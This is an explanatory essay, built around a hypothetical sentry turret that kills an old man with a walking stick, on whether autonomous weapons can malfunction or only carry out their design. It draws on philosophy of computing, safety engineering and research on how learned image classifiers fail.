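# Whether an automated weapon can malfunction or only do what it was programmed to do

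## How an automated turret gets from sensing to firing

An automated turret is a mounted gun that, once switched on, can detect, select and fire at targets without a person approving each shot. The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles, since 1980. Since the 2000s, firms in South Korea and Israel have built smaller guns that watch borders and bases for people, and in July 2026 the US Marine Corps picked a robotic machine gun for use against drones. These guns are autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the official American definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, notes in its explanation of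 the Geneva arms talks on these weapons that they don't have to use artificial intelligence, and that the person operating one may not know which target it will strike, or when.

Suppose a gun of this kind guards an ammunition depot. An old man wanders in through a gap in the fence with a walking stick under his arm and does not hear the loudspeaker warning to turn back. The gun's software labels the stick a rifle, and the gun fires and kills him.

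Many people would say the gun malfunctioned, since nobody wanted it to shoot a man with a stick. Others would answer that a programmed machine can only carry out its design, so the error lies with whoever designed the gun or put it there. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey of the field by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), takes this second view in passing, stating that control systems "do only what they are programmed to do", however complex the programming. A third group would object that nobody programmed the gun to take sticks for rifles. Its software learned to recognise rifles from example pictures, and such software fails in ways that nobody wrote down or expected. Understanding where these groups disagree requires knowing what happens inside the gun between the man's appearance and the shot.

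### From the sensor to the trigger

SIPRI divides the operation of any autonomous machine into sensing, deciding and acting. For a gun, it helps to use smaller steps. The depot turret is a hypothetical example, but its parts are ordinary.

The turret's sensors are a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a laser range finder, and they output only numbers. Each camera produces a grid of brightness values many times a second, and the range finder measures a distance. (A radar would measure the position and speed of whatever reflected its signal.) Detection software then compares successive frames, finds a region that is warm or moving, and draws a box around it. At this stage the box could hold a man, a deer or a plastic sheet in the wind. A tracking routine links the boxes from frame to frame to calculate a path, a speed and a heading.

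The next step is classification, which labels the object in the box. The depot turret gives each of its four possible labels (person with rifle, person without weapon, animal, vehicle) a score between 0 and 1.

The engagement rule uses this information to determine whether the turret may fire. In the depot turret, the rule has four conditions. The top label must be "person with rifle". Its score must be at least 0.9 for twenty consecutive frames. The person must be inside the fence. Ten seconds after a loudspeaker warning, he must be no farther from the depot buildings than he was when warned, which the designers use to check that he has not turned back. If all four conditions hold, motors aim the gun slightly ahead of the target, because a bullet needs about a quarter of a second to cover 200 metres and a walking man moves nearly 40 centimetres in that time. An electric actuator pulls the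 trigger, the gun fires a burst, and the software checks whether the target is still moving. On some guns, the automation continues to the end of this sequence. GulfLINK, a US military information site, lists "kill assessment and cease fire" among the functions that the Phalanx carries out automatically.

A person's role in this chain is usually described in relation to a "loop". With a human *in* the loop, the gun cannot fire until somebody approves the shot. With a human *on* the loop, the gun fires unless a supervisor stops it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody supervises in real time. The depot turret has a human on the loop. One operator watches the screens of eight turrets, sees the box and its label, and has ten seconds after the warning to press a stop button. The value of this veto depends a good deal on how much time the operator has. SIPRI cites figures for systems that shoot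 down anti-tank missiles just before they hit a tank. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, which leaves no time for a human decision. When the target is a person on foot, the operator has time to intervene if they are looking at the right screen.

### Written rules and learned classifiers

The engagement rule and the classifier are both software, and they came into being in quite different ways.

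A person wrote the rule the gun follows. The simplest written rule in any weapon is probably the landmine's, which SIPRI uses as its example: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilograms, detonate. The Phalanx has a more elaborate rule that comes down to three tests: whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it keeps to its predicted path, and whether its speed is between a lower and an upper limit. If the object passes all three, the gun may engage. The crew can adjust the speed limits by hand. Anyone who has the rule can work out on paper, before the gun leaves the factory, what it will do with a given object. The rule is also blunt, because those three tests alone can't distinguish an airliner from a missile flying the same path at the same speed. This is one reason crews load the flight paths of civilian aircraft into air-defence systems during operations.

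Nobody can write a rule like that for "rifle". A small colour picture, 224 pixels by 224, consists of about 150,000 numbers, and a rifle can appear in it at any angle, in any light, or half hidden. Engineers instead collect many thousands of pictures and have people label them. They choose a mathematical formula that takes in a picture's numbers and gives each label a score, with the scores adding up to 1. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values, so the first scores are useless.

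Training adjusts the formula's parameters. For each picture, a program computes a penalty, usually minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's score. If the formula gave "rifle" a score of 0.9 for a picture of a rifle, the penalty is about 0.1; if it gave 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The program then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the penalty, shifts each one a little in that direction, and moves on to the next batch of pictures. After many rounds, the penalties are small. The engineers then freeze the parameters, test the formula on pictures not used in training, and copy it into every gun.

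People therefore chose the shape of the formula, the list of labels, the pictures, the penalty, and the moment to stop. But nobody chose the value of any particular parameter, and an engineer who read through the finished software would find no line that defines a long thin object under the arm as a rifle. According to SIPRI, programmers of handcrafted software are entirely responsible for defining both the problem and the way to solve it, while machine learning spares them from having to define either explicitly.

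Once engineers have frozen a learned classifier's parameters, it is a fixed calculation that normally gives the same picture the same score, so it does not behave at random. Algorithms that make random choices exist, but SIPRI notes that engineers rarely use them in weapons and other systems where a failure can kill. When a trained classifier surprises people, it is because they could not work out its answer beforehand.

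The depot turret contains both sorts of software. Its trained classifier gave the old man's stick a score of 0.97 and passed that score to a rule, written by a programmer, that requires "at least 0.9".

### Real turrets and the people who supervise them

Guns that fire on a sensor reading are not new. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, describes most of the older ones as defensive, often fixed in place with an operator nearby, and limited to set "target profiles".

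The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill on its own, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles, so its 1,550-round magazine lasts about twenty seconds. Navies publish so little about the human role that SIPRI could only assume guns of this class normally run with a human on the loop. RTX, the manufacturer, says in *Last line of defense* that the current version has control stations where operators can identify a target by eye before the gun engages it.

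Sentry guns aimed at people are much rarer. SIPRI found three models in 2017, all of which detect people mainly by heat and movement and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Samsung's SGR-A1, from South Korea, and the Israeli Sentry Tech, which has guarded the Gaza border, reportedly only alert an operator, who takes over the gun and decides whether to shoot. But accounts of the SGR-A1 differ. Velez-Green, writing for Lawfare, says it guards the demilitarised zone between the Koreas and can identify and destroy targets by itself. SIPRI says the gun never served in the zone, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there, and has since gone out of use. SIPRI's account is more detailed, but it too rests largely on press reports.

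The third model, the Super aEgis II from the South Korean firm DODAAM, can supposedly lock on to a person three kilometres away in daylight. DODAAM built it to run the whole sequence without human help. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the firm added safeguards, including a mode that requires an operator to type a password before the gun can fire. DODAAM told the BBC that every customer had chosen this mode. StrategyPage (2020), a weaker source, reports that most of the safety features can be changed at a customer's request, and that it is unclear whether the gun has ever shot anyone automatically.

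The newest of these guns is the Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun mount made by the American firm Allen Control Systems. The company announced the Marine Corps award on 20 July 2026, according to Roaten's *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*, and the Marines will mount the gun on light vehicles that defend against drones. Military Times describes it as detecting and tracking drones and then aiming automatically. Accounts differ on whether a human must fire it. TechSpot reports the maker as saying that an operator must give the command, and Mathews (2025), who visited the company for Fortune, wrote that the software aims "so a human can shoot". But Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls the system fully autonomous with a human on the loop, which would mean it can fire without a command while a person supervises.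 The Bullfrog may be able to work both ways, as the Super aEgis II can, but the published accounts do not settle this.

American policy allows either. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require them to approve each shot. It also exempts supervised guns from top-level review if they defend bases or vehicles against objects such as missiles and drones. The depot turret fires at people, so under this directive it would need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development, and a second round of approvals before anyone could field it. The policy may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to a Bloomberg story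 that Formosa Deportiva published in Spanish as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

### Five layers, forty copies and four incidents

When a gun kills the wrong person, the fault can lie at any of five layers. The top layer is the purpose, which is what the people who order and use the weapon want from it. The depot turret's purpose is to keep armed intruders away from the ammunition and hurt nobody else. The specification is the written statement of what the weapon is supposed to do, and it can leave out things that everybody wanted. The design is the plan for meeting the specification, including the choice of cameras and classifier and the threshold of 0.9. The code is strictly part of the design, but it is treated as a separate layer because a programmer can type something other than what the plan called for. The bottom layer is the physical machine, including its steel,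 motors, lenses and chips. Every layer below a fault can work correctly, so a gun may match its code exactly and still violate its specification.

Some people call trouble at any of these layers a "malfunction", while others use the word only for some layers, and much of the dispute is about which layers count. The Pentagon uses "malfunction" narrowly and "failure" as the broader term. Its directive lists malfunctions and human error among the causes of failure, as Human Rights Watch (2023) discussed in its review. The earlier version of the directive, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised, also listed jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The Pentagon wants to prevent failures from leading to an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack.

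Philosophers distinguish a *type*, which is a model of weapon or a program, from a *token*, which is one individual copy of it. If the maker has sold forty depot turrets, they are forty tokens of one type, with the same drawings, code and frozen parameters. A part can break in one turret while the other thirty-nine work well, but a design error is present in all forty from the day of delivery.

In four hypothetical cases, each at a different depot and on a different day, something goes wrong and a turret kills someone its operators did not mean to kill. In each case, the operator fails to stop it.

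Turret seventeen is firing at an armed raider, as everyone intended, when the steel pin that joins the gun to its turning motor shears. The gun swings round, still firing, and kills a guard at the gate. The software sends the correct angle throughout, and the pins in the other turrets hold.

In the case of the reversed comparison, the victim is a hunter who has climbed the fence at night after his dog, carrying a rifle. He hears the warning and walks back. The turret is designed to hold fire if he is farther from the buildings than he was at the warning, but in the routine that runs after dark, a programmer typed "less than" instead of "greater than". The maker ran its acceptance tests in daylight, so nobody noticed the error, and all forty turrets contain the same line.

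A raider changes his mind and stops at the warning, leaves his rifle hanging from its sling and raises both hands. The classifier correctly returns "person with rifle". He has not moved away, so the fourth condition also holds, and the gun fires and kills him. Nobody had specified what the turret should do when someone surrenders, although everyone involved would have wanted it to hold fire. The idea was already available, since the SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms held high as a sign of surrender, as SIPRI noted.

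The turret killed the old man because its classifier mistook his walking stick for a weapon. The camera was clean, the motors worked, and the processor executed every instruction correctly. In the maker's tests, the classifier had mistaken an unarmed person for an armed one about once in a thousand cases, though never because of a walking stick. It is hard to say whether the fault belongs to the code or the design. The classifier's parameters are part of both, but no programmer wrote them and no plan listed their values.

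## The case that the weapon only does what it was programmed to do

People who hold this view do not need to know whether the old man died because of the turret's code or the plan behind it. They argue that people produced both, so any mistake was made by people and not by the gun. SIPRI put the idea in half a sentence. Philosophers of computing and safety engineers have worked it out in far more detail, but they write about software in general, and their examples are mostly things like word processors, video games and spacecraft. None of them discusses a gun that picks its own targets, so applying their argument to the depot turret goes further than they do.

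### Turing's two kinds of mistake

The argument rests on a distinction from Turing (1950), who thought the claim that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of mistake. An *error of functioning* happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. An *error of conclusion* can happen only when people attach a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that types a false equation has made an error of conclusion, even if all its parts are working properly. Turing's extreme example was a machine that types "0 = 1" over and over.

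Philosophers like to discuss "abstract machines", which are mathematical fictions with no parts that could break. By definition these cannot make errors of functioning, and Turing agreed that in this sense machines never make mistakes. But he saw no reason to say that machines cannot make errors of conclusion.

In the depot turret, the sheared pin is an error of functioning. The score of 0.97 for the walking stick is an error of conclusion, since it is only a number until somebody takes it to mean "this man has a rifle". Turing said that the machine itself makes errors of conclusion. The claim that such errors belong instead to the people who designed it came later.

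### Why one copy of a program cannot be worse than another

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) presents the most careful version of that claim. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) had already classified the ways computing systems go wrong and concluded that only one of them is a "malfunction" in the sense philosophers usually give the word.

Floridi and colleagues begin with ordinary objects. A token *dysfunctions* if and only if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one may justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions, because now and then it fails to start the car when a normal one would. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not, provided it hits as often as other guns of the same model. What counts is the token's capacity and not a single result, so a sound anti-aircraft missile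 can miss its target without dysfunctioning. And if a whole model of ballpoint pen writes badly, none of the pens dysfunctions, because each writes as well as anyone can expect of that model. The trouble lies in the design. (The definition leans heavily on "justifiably expect", and Floridi and colleagues admit that they have not fully analysed the phrase.)

An artefact can also do its job but cause harm as a side effect. Some Olympus film cameras took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer. Floridi and colleagues call this *misfunction* and define it separately for tokens and types. A token misfunctions if using it has a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it and that normal tokens of the same type lack. A type misfunctions if its tokens typically have such a side effect and a comparable type with the same function could, in principle, avoid it. They mention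 a gas oven that scorched the kitchen floor because its makers left out a heat shield. Every oven of that model did this, and a maker has to recall such a product because it has no sound copy to offer as a replacement.

Cars pollute, yet few people would say that a car malfunctions whenever its engine runs. Floridi and colleagues explain this by arguing that the harm is unavoidable. An oven that burns the floor is different because other ovens cook without doing so, whereas burning petrol always produces exhaust. They expect that people may come to see exhaust as a misfunction once clean cars are common and cost about the same as petrol cars.

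Their three theses apply these definitions to software, where the type is roughly the compiled program and a token is one installed copy:

1. A software token cannot dysfunction, hardware aside, because it cannot be less reliable or less effective than other tokens of its type.
2. A software token does not misfunction in isolation, because all tokens inherit the same design and there is no "normal" one to compare it with.
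3. A software type misfunctions only by comparison, when its tokens have a side effect that tokens of a comparable type would not have.

The first thesis rests on a difference between programs and physical tools. A factory makes each screwdriver from a separate piece of steel, so one may come out softer than the rest, and all of them wear. A program is a sequence of instructions, so copying it reproduces the same sequence, and running it ten thousand times does not change it. One copy of a program therefore cannot be worse than another. If a copy contains a different instruction, either the chip or disc that stores it has corrupted it, which is a hardware fault, or somebody has edited it, which makes it a copy of a different program.

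Floridi and colleagues give the example of a programmer who means to write a program that multiplies two whole numbers, x and y, but writes one that adds them. A user who enters 3 and 4 expects 12 and gets 7. On their account, the user's copy has not malfunctioned. It should be judged by whether it computes x + y, which it does perfectly, as does every other copy. The programmer made the mistake once, when writing the program, and it is one "for which only the designer can be deemed responsible".

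Testing may not reveal such a mistake. Adding and multiplying two whole numbers give the same answer only for 0 and 0, and for 2 and 2. A tester who tried only those two pairs would approve the program, even though it gives the wrong answer for 3 and 4.

When a correct program goes wrong because of the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, Floridi and colleagues place the error in the compiler's design, since the compiler is a program too. They treat a 2008 incident the same way. An update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file called boot.ini, which is also the name of a file that the operating system needs to start, and several thousand computers would not start afterwards. The damage appeared on individual machines, but every copy of the update contained the same mistake.

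### What the view concedes

Nobody in this debate denies that computers break. Chips overheat, and a scratch on a disc can corrupt an instruction. Floridi and colleagues attribute such failures to the hardware. In one depot turret, a faulty memory chip might change the stored threshold from 0.9 to 0.1. That turret would be worse than the other thirty-nine, and on this view it would be malfunctioning.

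In their third thesis, Floridi and colleagues also concede that a type of software can misfunction in comparison with a rival. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user types in a left-to-right language, switches to a right-to-left one and then indents the text. Every copy does this, so no single copy misfunctions. But if OpenOffice Writer does the same job without restarting, then Word, as a type, misfunctions by comparison. When a referee asked what they would say if Word were the only word processor, they answered that a possible rival is enough, if it meets the same general requirements and lacks the fault. They still doubt that this is a genuine malfunction of software, since it is always due to an error in the design or the specification.

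The type test gives an uncertain result for the depot turret. The gun can still stop armed raiders, so killing the old man looks like a side effect rather than a loss of function. Floridi and colleagues treat avoiding harm as a constraint on how an artefact does its job, not as part of its function, because, as they argue for cameras, a list of harms to avoid would never end. The same reasoning would rule out defining the turret's function as stopping raiders *without hurting anyone else*. Whether the type misfunctions then depends on the alternatives, and their standard for these is inconsistent. For cars, an alternative must be about as useful and available without extraordinary effort, but for the lone word processor it only has to be possible.

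Suppose every classifier mistakes an unarmed person for an armed one about once in a thousand cases. By the standard for cars, the old man's death is a regrettable side effect, like exhaust from a petrol engine, and not a misfunction. The turret does misfunction by the standard for the word processor if somebody can coherently describe a better turret. The standard for cars seems closer to how people talk about defective products, but it has the awkward implication that no gun misfunctions if the whole industry makes poor classifiers.

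### Dewhurst's stricter version

Another philosopher, Dewhurst, argued in *Mechanistic miscomputation* (2014) that a programmer's mistake cannot make a physically sound computer miscompute, though he still thought that hardware faults could cause miscomputation. He gave up that exception in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020).

He sorts everything that people call miscomputation into design errors and hardware faults. He counts bad specifications, faulty manufacture, bad programming and, with some stretching of the word "designer", misuse by the operator as design errors. In all of these, somebody outside the computer made the mistake. As for hardware faults, a machine that catches fire has stopped computing, so it isn't computing wrongly.

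A harder case is a machine that keeps running but gives wrong answers, which Dewhurst illustrates with a single logic gate. An AND gate is a circuit that outputs a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If its sensitivity drifts until one input is enough, it becomes an OR gate. Dewhurst agrees that the component has malfunctioned but denies that it miscomputes, because a gate can only respond to voltages as its physical structure dictates, whatever its designer intended. The structure has changed, so the gate now correctly computes OR instead of AND.

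Dewhurst accepts the word "miscomputation" in ordinary speech. He worries, though, that it lumps together problems with little in common, since a programming error and a manufacturing defect need different diagnoses and repairs. That worry is sensible, but his argument also shows how little it means to say that a turret "computed correctly". If a machine's structure determines the rule it should follow, then every working computer computes correctly, including one that classifies every passer-by as a rifleman. He allows one possible exception, under a rival theory that he rejects. If computing essentially involves representing things in the world, as that theory holds, then some false representations might count as miscomputations, especially those that hardware faults cause.

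### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers have reached a similar position for practical reasons. The bluntest statement of it is the Entropic Thoughts essay *Software Never Fails*, which defines a failure as an event after which a component no longer does what its designers intended. Examples include a fan blade snapping or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a memory chip. A design error, by contrast, is present from the first minute of use, even if nobody notices it for years. Software can contain design errors, but it does not wear out or rearrange itself, so it never goes from working to broken.

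The essay examines ten well-known cases and finds no software failure in any of them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for instance, a sensor failed, and the flight software responded to the false reading as designed, by helping to push the nose down. The absence of software failures is weak evidence because the definition guaranteed it. Only a program that spontaneously changed itself would have counted as a failure. The cases do show how much damage a system can do while its software follows its design.

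*The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, by the MIT aeronautics professor Leveson, examines five accidents of the late 1990s in which software played a part. In most of them, the hardware and software components met their specifications, and the accident came from how they interacted. Leveson calls software "pure design", meaning that all its errors are design errors, and she questions whether "failure" is a meaningful word for it.

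This view matters in practice when engineers design backups. The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. It carried a primary and a backup computer to calculate its position and orientation. Its engineers had planned for random hardware faults, where it makes sense for a faulty computer to shut down and let the other take over. During the flight, both computers received the same unexpected value and shut down, as the engineers had designed them to do.

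Multiplying the failure rates of a system and its backup gives the chance that both will fail only if they fail independently. Entropic Thoughts describes a company whose database fails about once in five years, a chance of 0.2 a year. The company adds a standby copy and calculates that both will fail in only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of years. But if an unusual command makes the software fill one disc with log files, the same command will probably fill the other.

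The same calculation goes wrong for a turret. Suppose that after the old man's death, the depot's managers install a second computer in each gun and require both to agree before it fires. This helps a great deal against broken hardware, just as a second steel pin might well have saved the guard at the gate. It would also help against the classifier's mistakes if the two computers erred independently. If each mistook an unarmed person for an armed one once in a thousand cases, both would do so only once in a million. But the second computer has the same parameters and receives the same picture, so it makes the same mistakes and the rate stays at one in a thousand.

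Backups can even do harm. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, recall that in 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. They count redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways of making a system safe. They prefer removing the hazard, simplifying the system or adding interlocks, which physically prevent a dangerous action. On the depot turret, a steel stop that keeps the barrel from pointing at the gate would protect the guard whatever the software computed.

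Leveson also wants specifications to state what a system must not do. She found that software specifications rarely do this and that some industry standards forbid it. In this respect the view is good engineering advice, even for someone who dislikes its vocabulary. An engineer who believes that accidents start with broken parts would probably spend money on sturdier ones, and might never ask what the turret does when a man with a rifle puts his hands up.

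### From written code to trained parameters

Floridi and colleagues had in mind programs written by people, and in their example someone typed the wrong operation. The depot turret's classifier contains no such error, but the argument still applies as long as the engineers froze the parameters before delivery.

A frozen classifier is a mathematical function. Like x + y, it gives one output for each input, however complicated it is. If someone at the factory had fed it the exact picture of the old man with his stick, it would have returned 0.97, and so would the copies in the other thirty-nine guns. Nothing happened to the classifier between delivery and the killing that could count as a failure. The error was there from the first day, much as the adding program's error with 3 and 4 existed before anyone entered those numbers.

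The maker's tests are also consistent with this view. The classifier agreed with the human labels on almost every test photograph, but that doesn't show that it computes what people wanted in the cases nobody tried. Similarly, a program that adds gives the same answers as one that multiplies for 0 and 0 and for 2 and 2, though they differ on most other inputs.

Turing's examples of errors of conclusion include one made by a machine that draws conclusions "by scientific induction", that is, by generalising from cases. He wrote that we must expect such a method to give wrong results occasionally. A classifier that generalises from labelled photographs is such a machine, and its mistake about the stick is the kind of error he expected from a machine that is working properly.

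Turing also explained how a machine can surprise people without malfunctioning. Machines often surprised him, he said, mainly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He called it a fallacy to assume that someone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Using only 1,000 units of storage, he had written a program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. The depot turret's classifier has millions of parameters, so its makers could know every one of them and still have no idea how it would classify a walking stick. On this view, their surprise at the result would not show that the gun had malfunctioned.

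Entropic Thoughts half-jokingly extends the argument to a learned system. A language model produced the essay's list of ten accidents and included one accident twice. The essay replaces the duplicate with the model itself, saying that its unreliability was built into its architecture from the start. The turret's classifier is a clearer example, because many language models choose their words partly at random.

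The condition about freezing matters because, if the maker let each turret keep adjusting its parameters at its own depot, the forty copies would come to differ, and one could become worse than the rest. A defender of the view could reply that the learning procedure is the real design and that every copy still carries it out. That reply seems consistent, but it counts as "design" a great deal that no designer has seen.

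### The argument and its verdict on the four incidents

Put together and applied to the turret, the argument runs as follows.

1. A machine malfunctions only if it departs from its design.
2. On sound hardware, a copy of a program carries out exactly the instructions and parameters it contains.
3. Those instructions and parameters are the program's design, and they are the same in every copy.
4. So, on sound hardware, no copy of a program departs from its design or performs worse than another copy. (From 2 and 3.)
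5. A learned classifier with frozen parameters is a program in this sense.
6. So, when a turret with sound hardware kills the wrong person, its software has not malfunctioned. Instead, the program does not meet the specification, or the specification does not match the purpose, or somebody has put the gun in a place it does not suit. (From 1, 4 and 5.)
7. People write specifications, make programs and decide where to put guns.
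8. So the error lies with people. (From 6 and 7.)

The steps follow well enough, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, dispute premise 2, and de Haas (2025), in *Can't software malfunction?*, summarises their objection that modern software is neither self-contained nor able to determine a machine's behaviour by itself. The argument depends most on premise 1, which is a choice of definition. Anyone who judges a gun by its specification or its purpose will reject that premise.

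The phrase "only the designer" also overstates the conclusion, which attributes the error to people without identifying them. Knowing who made an error does not by itself settle who deserves blame or who must pay compensation.

Turret seventeen malfunctioned when its pin sheared. It could no longer hold its aim, while the other thirty-nine turrets still could, so it dysfunctioned in Floridi and colleagues' sense and had an error of functioning in Turing's. Dewhurst would agree that the sheared pin was a malfunction and add that the gun's computer made no error.

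The reversed comparison, which killed the hunter, is the same kind of case as the adding program. All forty turrets correctly test for "less than", so replacing the gun with another copy would not have saved him. Anyone who holds this view must treat the finished code as the design, because the code does depart from the original plan, which was to test for "greater than". Floridi and colleagues accept this consequence when they say that the right standard for the botched program is x + y.

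In the case of the surrendering raider, the software did what its specification required, but the specification was incomplete. Leveson thinks this is the usual pattern. She writes that almost all aerospace accidents involving software come from flawed requirements or from misunderstandings about what the software should do. The probable cause of the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe, is similar. Sensors in the probe's legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not include this. The software apparently took the false signal for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up, and the probe hit the ground at 22 metres a second. The turret's makers likewise knew that people surrender but left this out of the specification. The turret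 may also misfunction as a type, even by the standard that Floridi and colleagues use for cars, if the SGR-A1 really can recognise raised arms and does the rest of the job about as well as the turret does.

The old man's death was also an error of conclusion, and on this view it was a design error that all forty guns shared. The designers here are the people who chose the training photographs, accepted an error rate of one in a thousand and set the threshold at 0.9. Whoever decided to install the classifier at the depot may share responsibility. Dewhurst points out, in a discussion of mental disorder, that a system can work exactly as it should and still do badly because it is in the wrong environment. His example, taken from the philosopher Justin Garson, is a child who becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home and is later diagnosed with conduct disorder somewhere safer. Similarly,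 if the classifier had learned from photographs of soldiers and raiders, it might have worked well at a remote desert base, but it was installed at a depot with a gap in its fence, where old men go for walks.

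## The case that learned perception fails in unexpected ways

People in the third group can accept nearly all of that argument, including the point that the classifier was the same fixed calculation in all forty guns from the start. But they deny that this calculation was a design in the ordinary sense, because nobody had it in mind. Nobody at the manufacturer knew that the classifier classified walking sticks as rifles, and reading the software could not have revealed it. A test would have revealed it only if a tester had thought to bring a walking stick.

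An automated weapon can do only what it was programmed to do and still fail in ways its users don't expect. Scharre (2016), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, holds both positions in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He writes that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do", then spends most of the report explaining why the people who use them will be surprised anyway. The dispute is therefore about whether "programmed" means the same thing for learned perception as it does for a program that adds instead of multiplying, where any competent reader of the code could find the mistake.

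### What training rewards

Many newer systems use a single learned network, called a detector, to both find and label objects. To train one, people draw a labelled box around every person, vehicle and animal in a large collection of pictures. The network proposes its own boxes, with scores for the possible labels, and a program computes a penalty. The penalty is larger when the correct label gets a low score, as it is for a classifier, and when the proposed box is further from the one a person drew. Engineers usually measure the match between two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their match is 0.67. Many tests count a detection as correct if the match is at least 0.5.

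Training adjusts the network only to lower the average of this penalty over the whole collection, so rare cases have little effect. Suppose five of 100,000 training pictures show a man with a stick under his arm, and the network gives the correct label a score of only 0.03 for each. The label penalty for each of those pictures is about 3.5, but together they add less than 0.0002 to the average. Raising the correct score on all the other pictures from 0.990 to 0.991 would lower the average by about 0.001, nearly six times the amount the five pictures add.

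The penalty also doesn't depend on how the network reaches its answers. If most of the people with rifles in the collection are standing on sand, a network that detects sand and a network that detects rifles will both get a low penalty.

Engineers then test the network on pictures it has not seen, and call good results *generalisation*. A network that had merely memorised its training pictures would fail this test. But the test pictures usually come from the same collection, with the same cameras, places and volunteers, so a network that checks for sand would pass.

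Reading the parameters does not help predict failures, because each one is used in the calculation for every picture, and its effect depends on the values of the others. Testing every picture is also impossible. A small colour picture contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits.

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, also noted that even the people who run a trained network do not fully understand what it has learned, and that nobody could formally prove how such a system would behave. Engineers can now prove some narrow properties of trained networks, for instance that no change below a certain size to one particular picture will alter its label. The old man would have been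 saved if the network never labelled an unarmed person "person with rifle". To prove that a network has this property, somebody would first have to define an unarmed person in terms of pixel values. Nobody can write that definition, which is why makers train classifiers.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

In the best-known military story about accidental cues, a network meant to recognise tanks had instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. UNIDIR repeats the story but warns that it may be apocryphal, so it is weak evidence.

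For *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from husky dogs on twenty photographs, which they chose so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Then they showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who knew some machine learning. Eight were right. The other two were a husky on snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. Ten of the students said they would trust the classifier. The researchers then showed them which parts of each picture had produced the answer, mostly patches of snow. After that, only three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

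Because the researchers rigged the photographs, the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens by accident. It does show that people who know the subject can look at a list of mostly correct answers and miss the reason behind them, and that the right tool can expose a bad cue if somebody applies it to a picture where the cue matters. In the depot turret's case, every long thin object under a human arm in the collected pictures might have been a rifle. The cue "long thin object under the arm" would then have worked perfectly in training and in every test on pictures from the same source.

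### Familiar objects in unfamiliar positions

A bad cue causes no errors until conditions change. Engineers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use *distribution shift*, and it can also cause a network to fail even if its cues were sensible.

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception-v3, a widely used classifier from Google, on three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects, such as a school bus and a fire engine. The classifier recognised the objects in their normal positions, but when they were rotated it gave the wrong label for 97 per cent of the possible poses, including one in which it labelled the school bus a punching bag.

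The 97 per cent is a share of all poses, however rarely each is encountered, and buses are nearly always upright. People's poses vary more, since they crouch, crawl, fall over and carry things on their heads.

The same experiment suggests that a second classifier may be a poor backup. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.4 per cent also fooled a second network trained on the same pictures, and 75.5 per cent fooled a detector trained on a different collection. Suppose the depot added a second computer with a different classifier, and each classifier made one mistake in a thousand. If they shared three quarters of their mistakes, as Inception-v3 and the detector did, both would be wrong in about one case in 1,300, compared with one in a million if their mistakes were independent.

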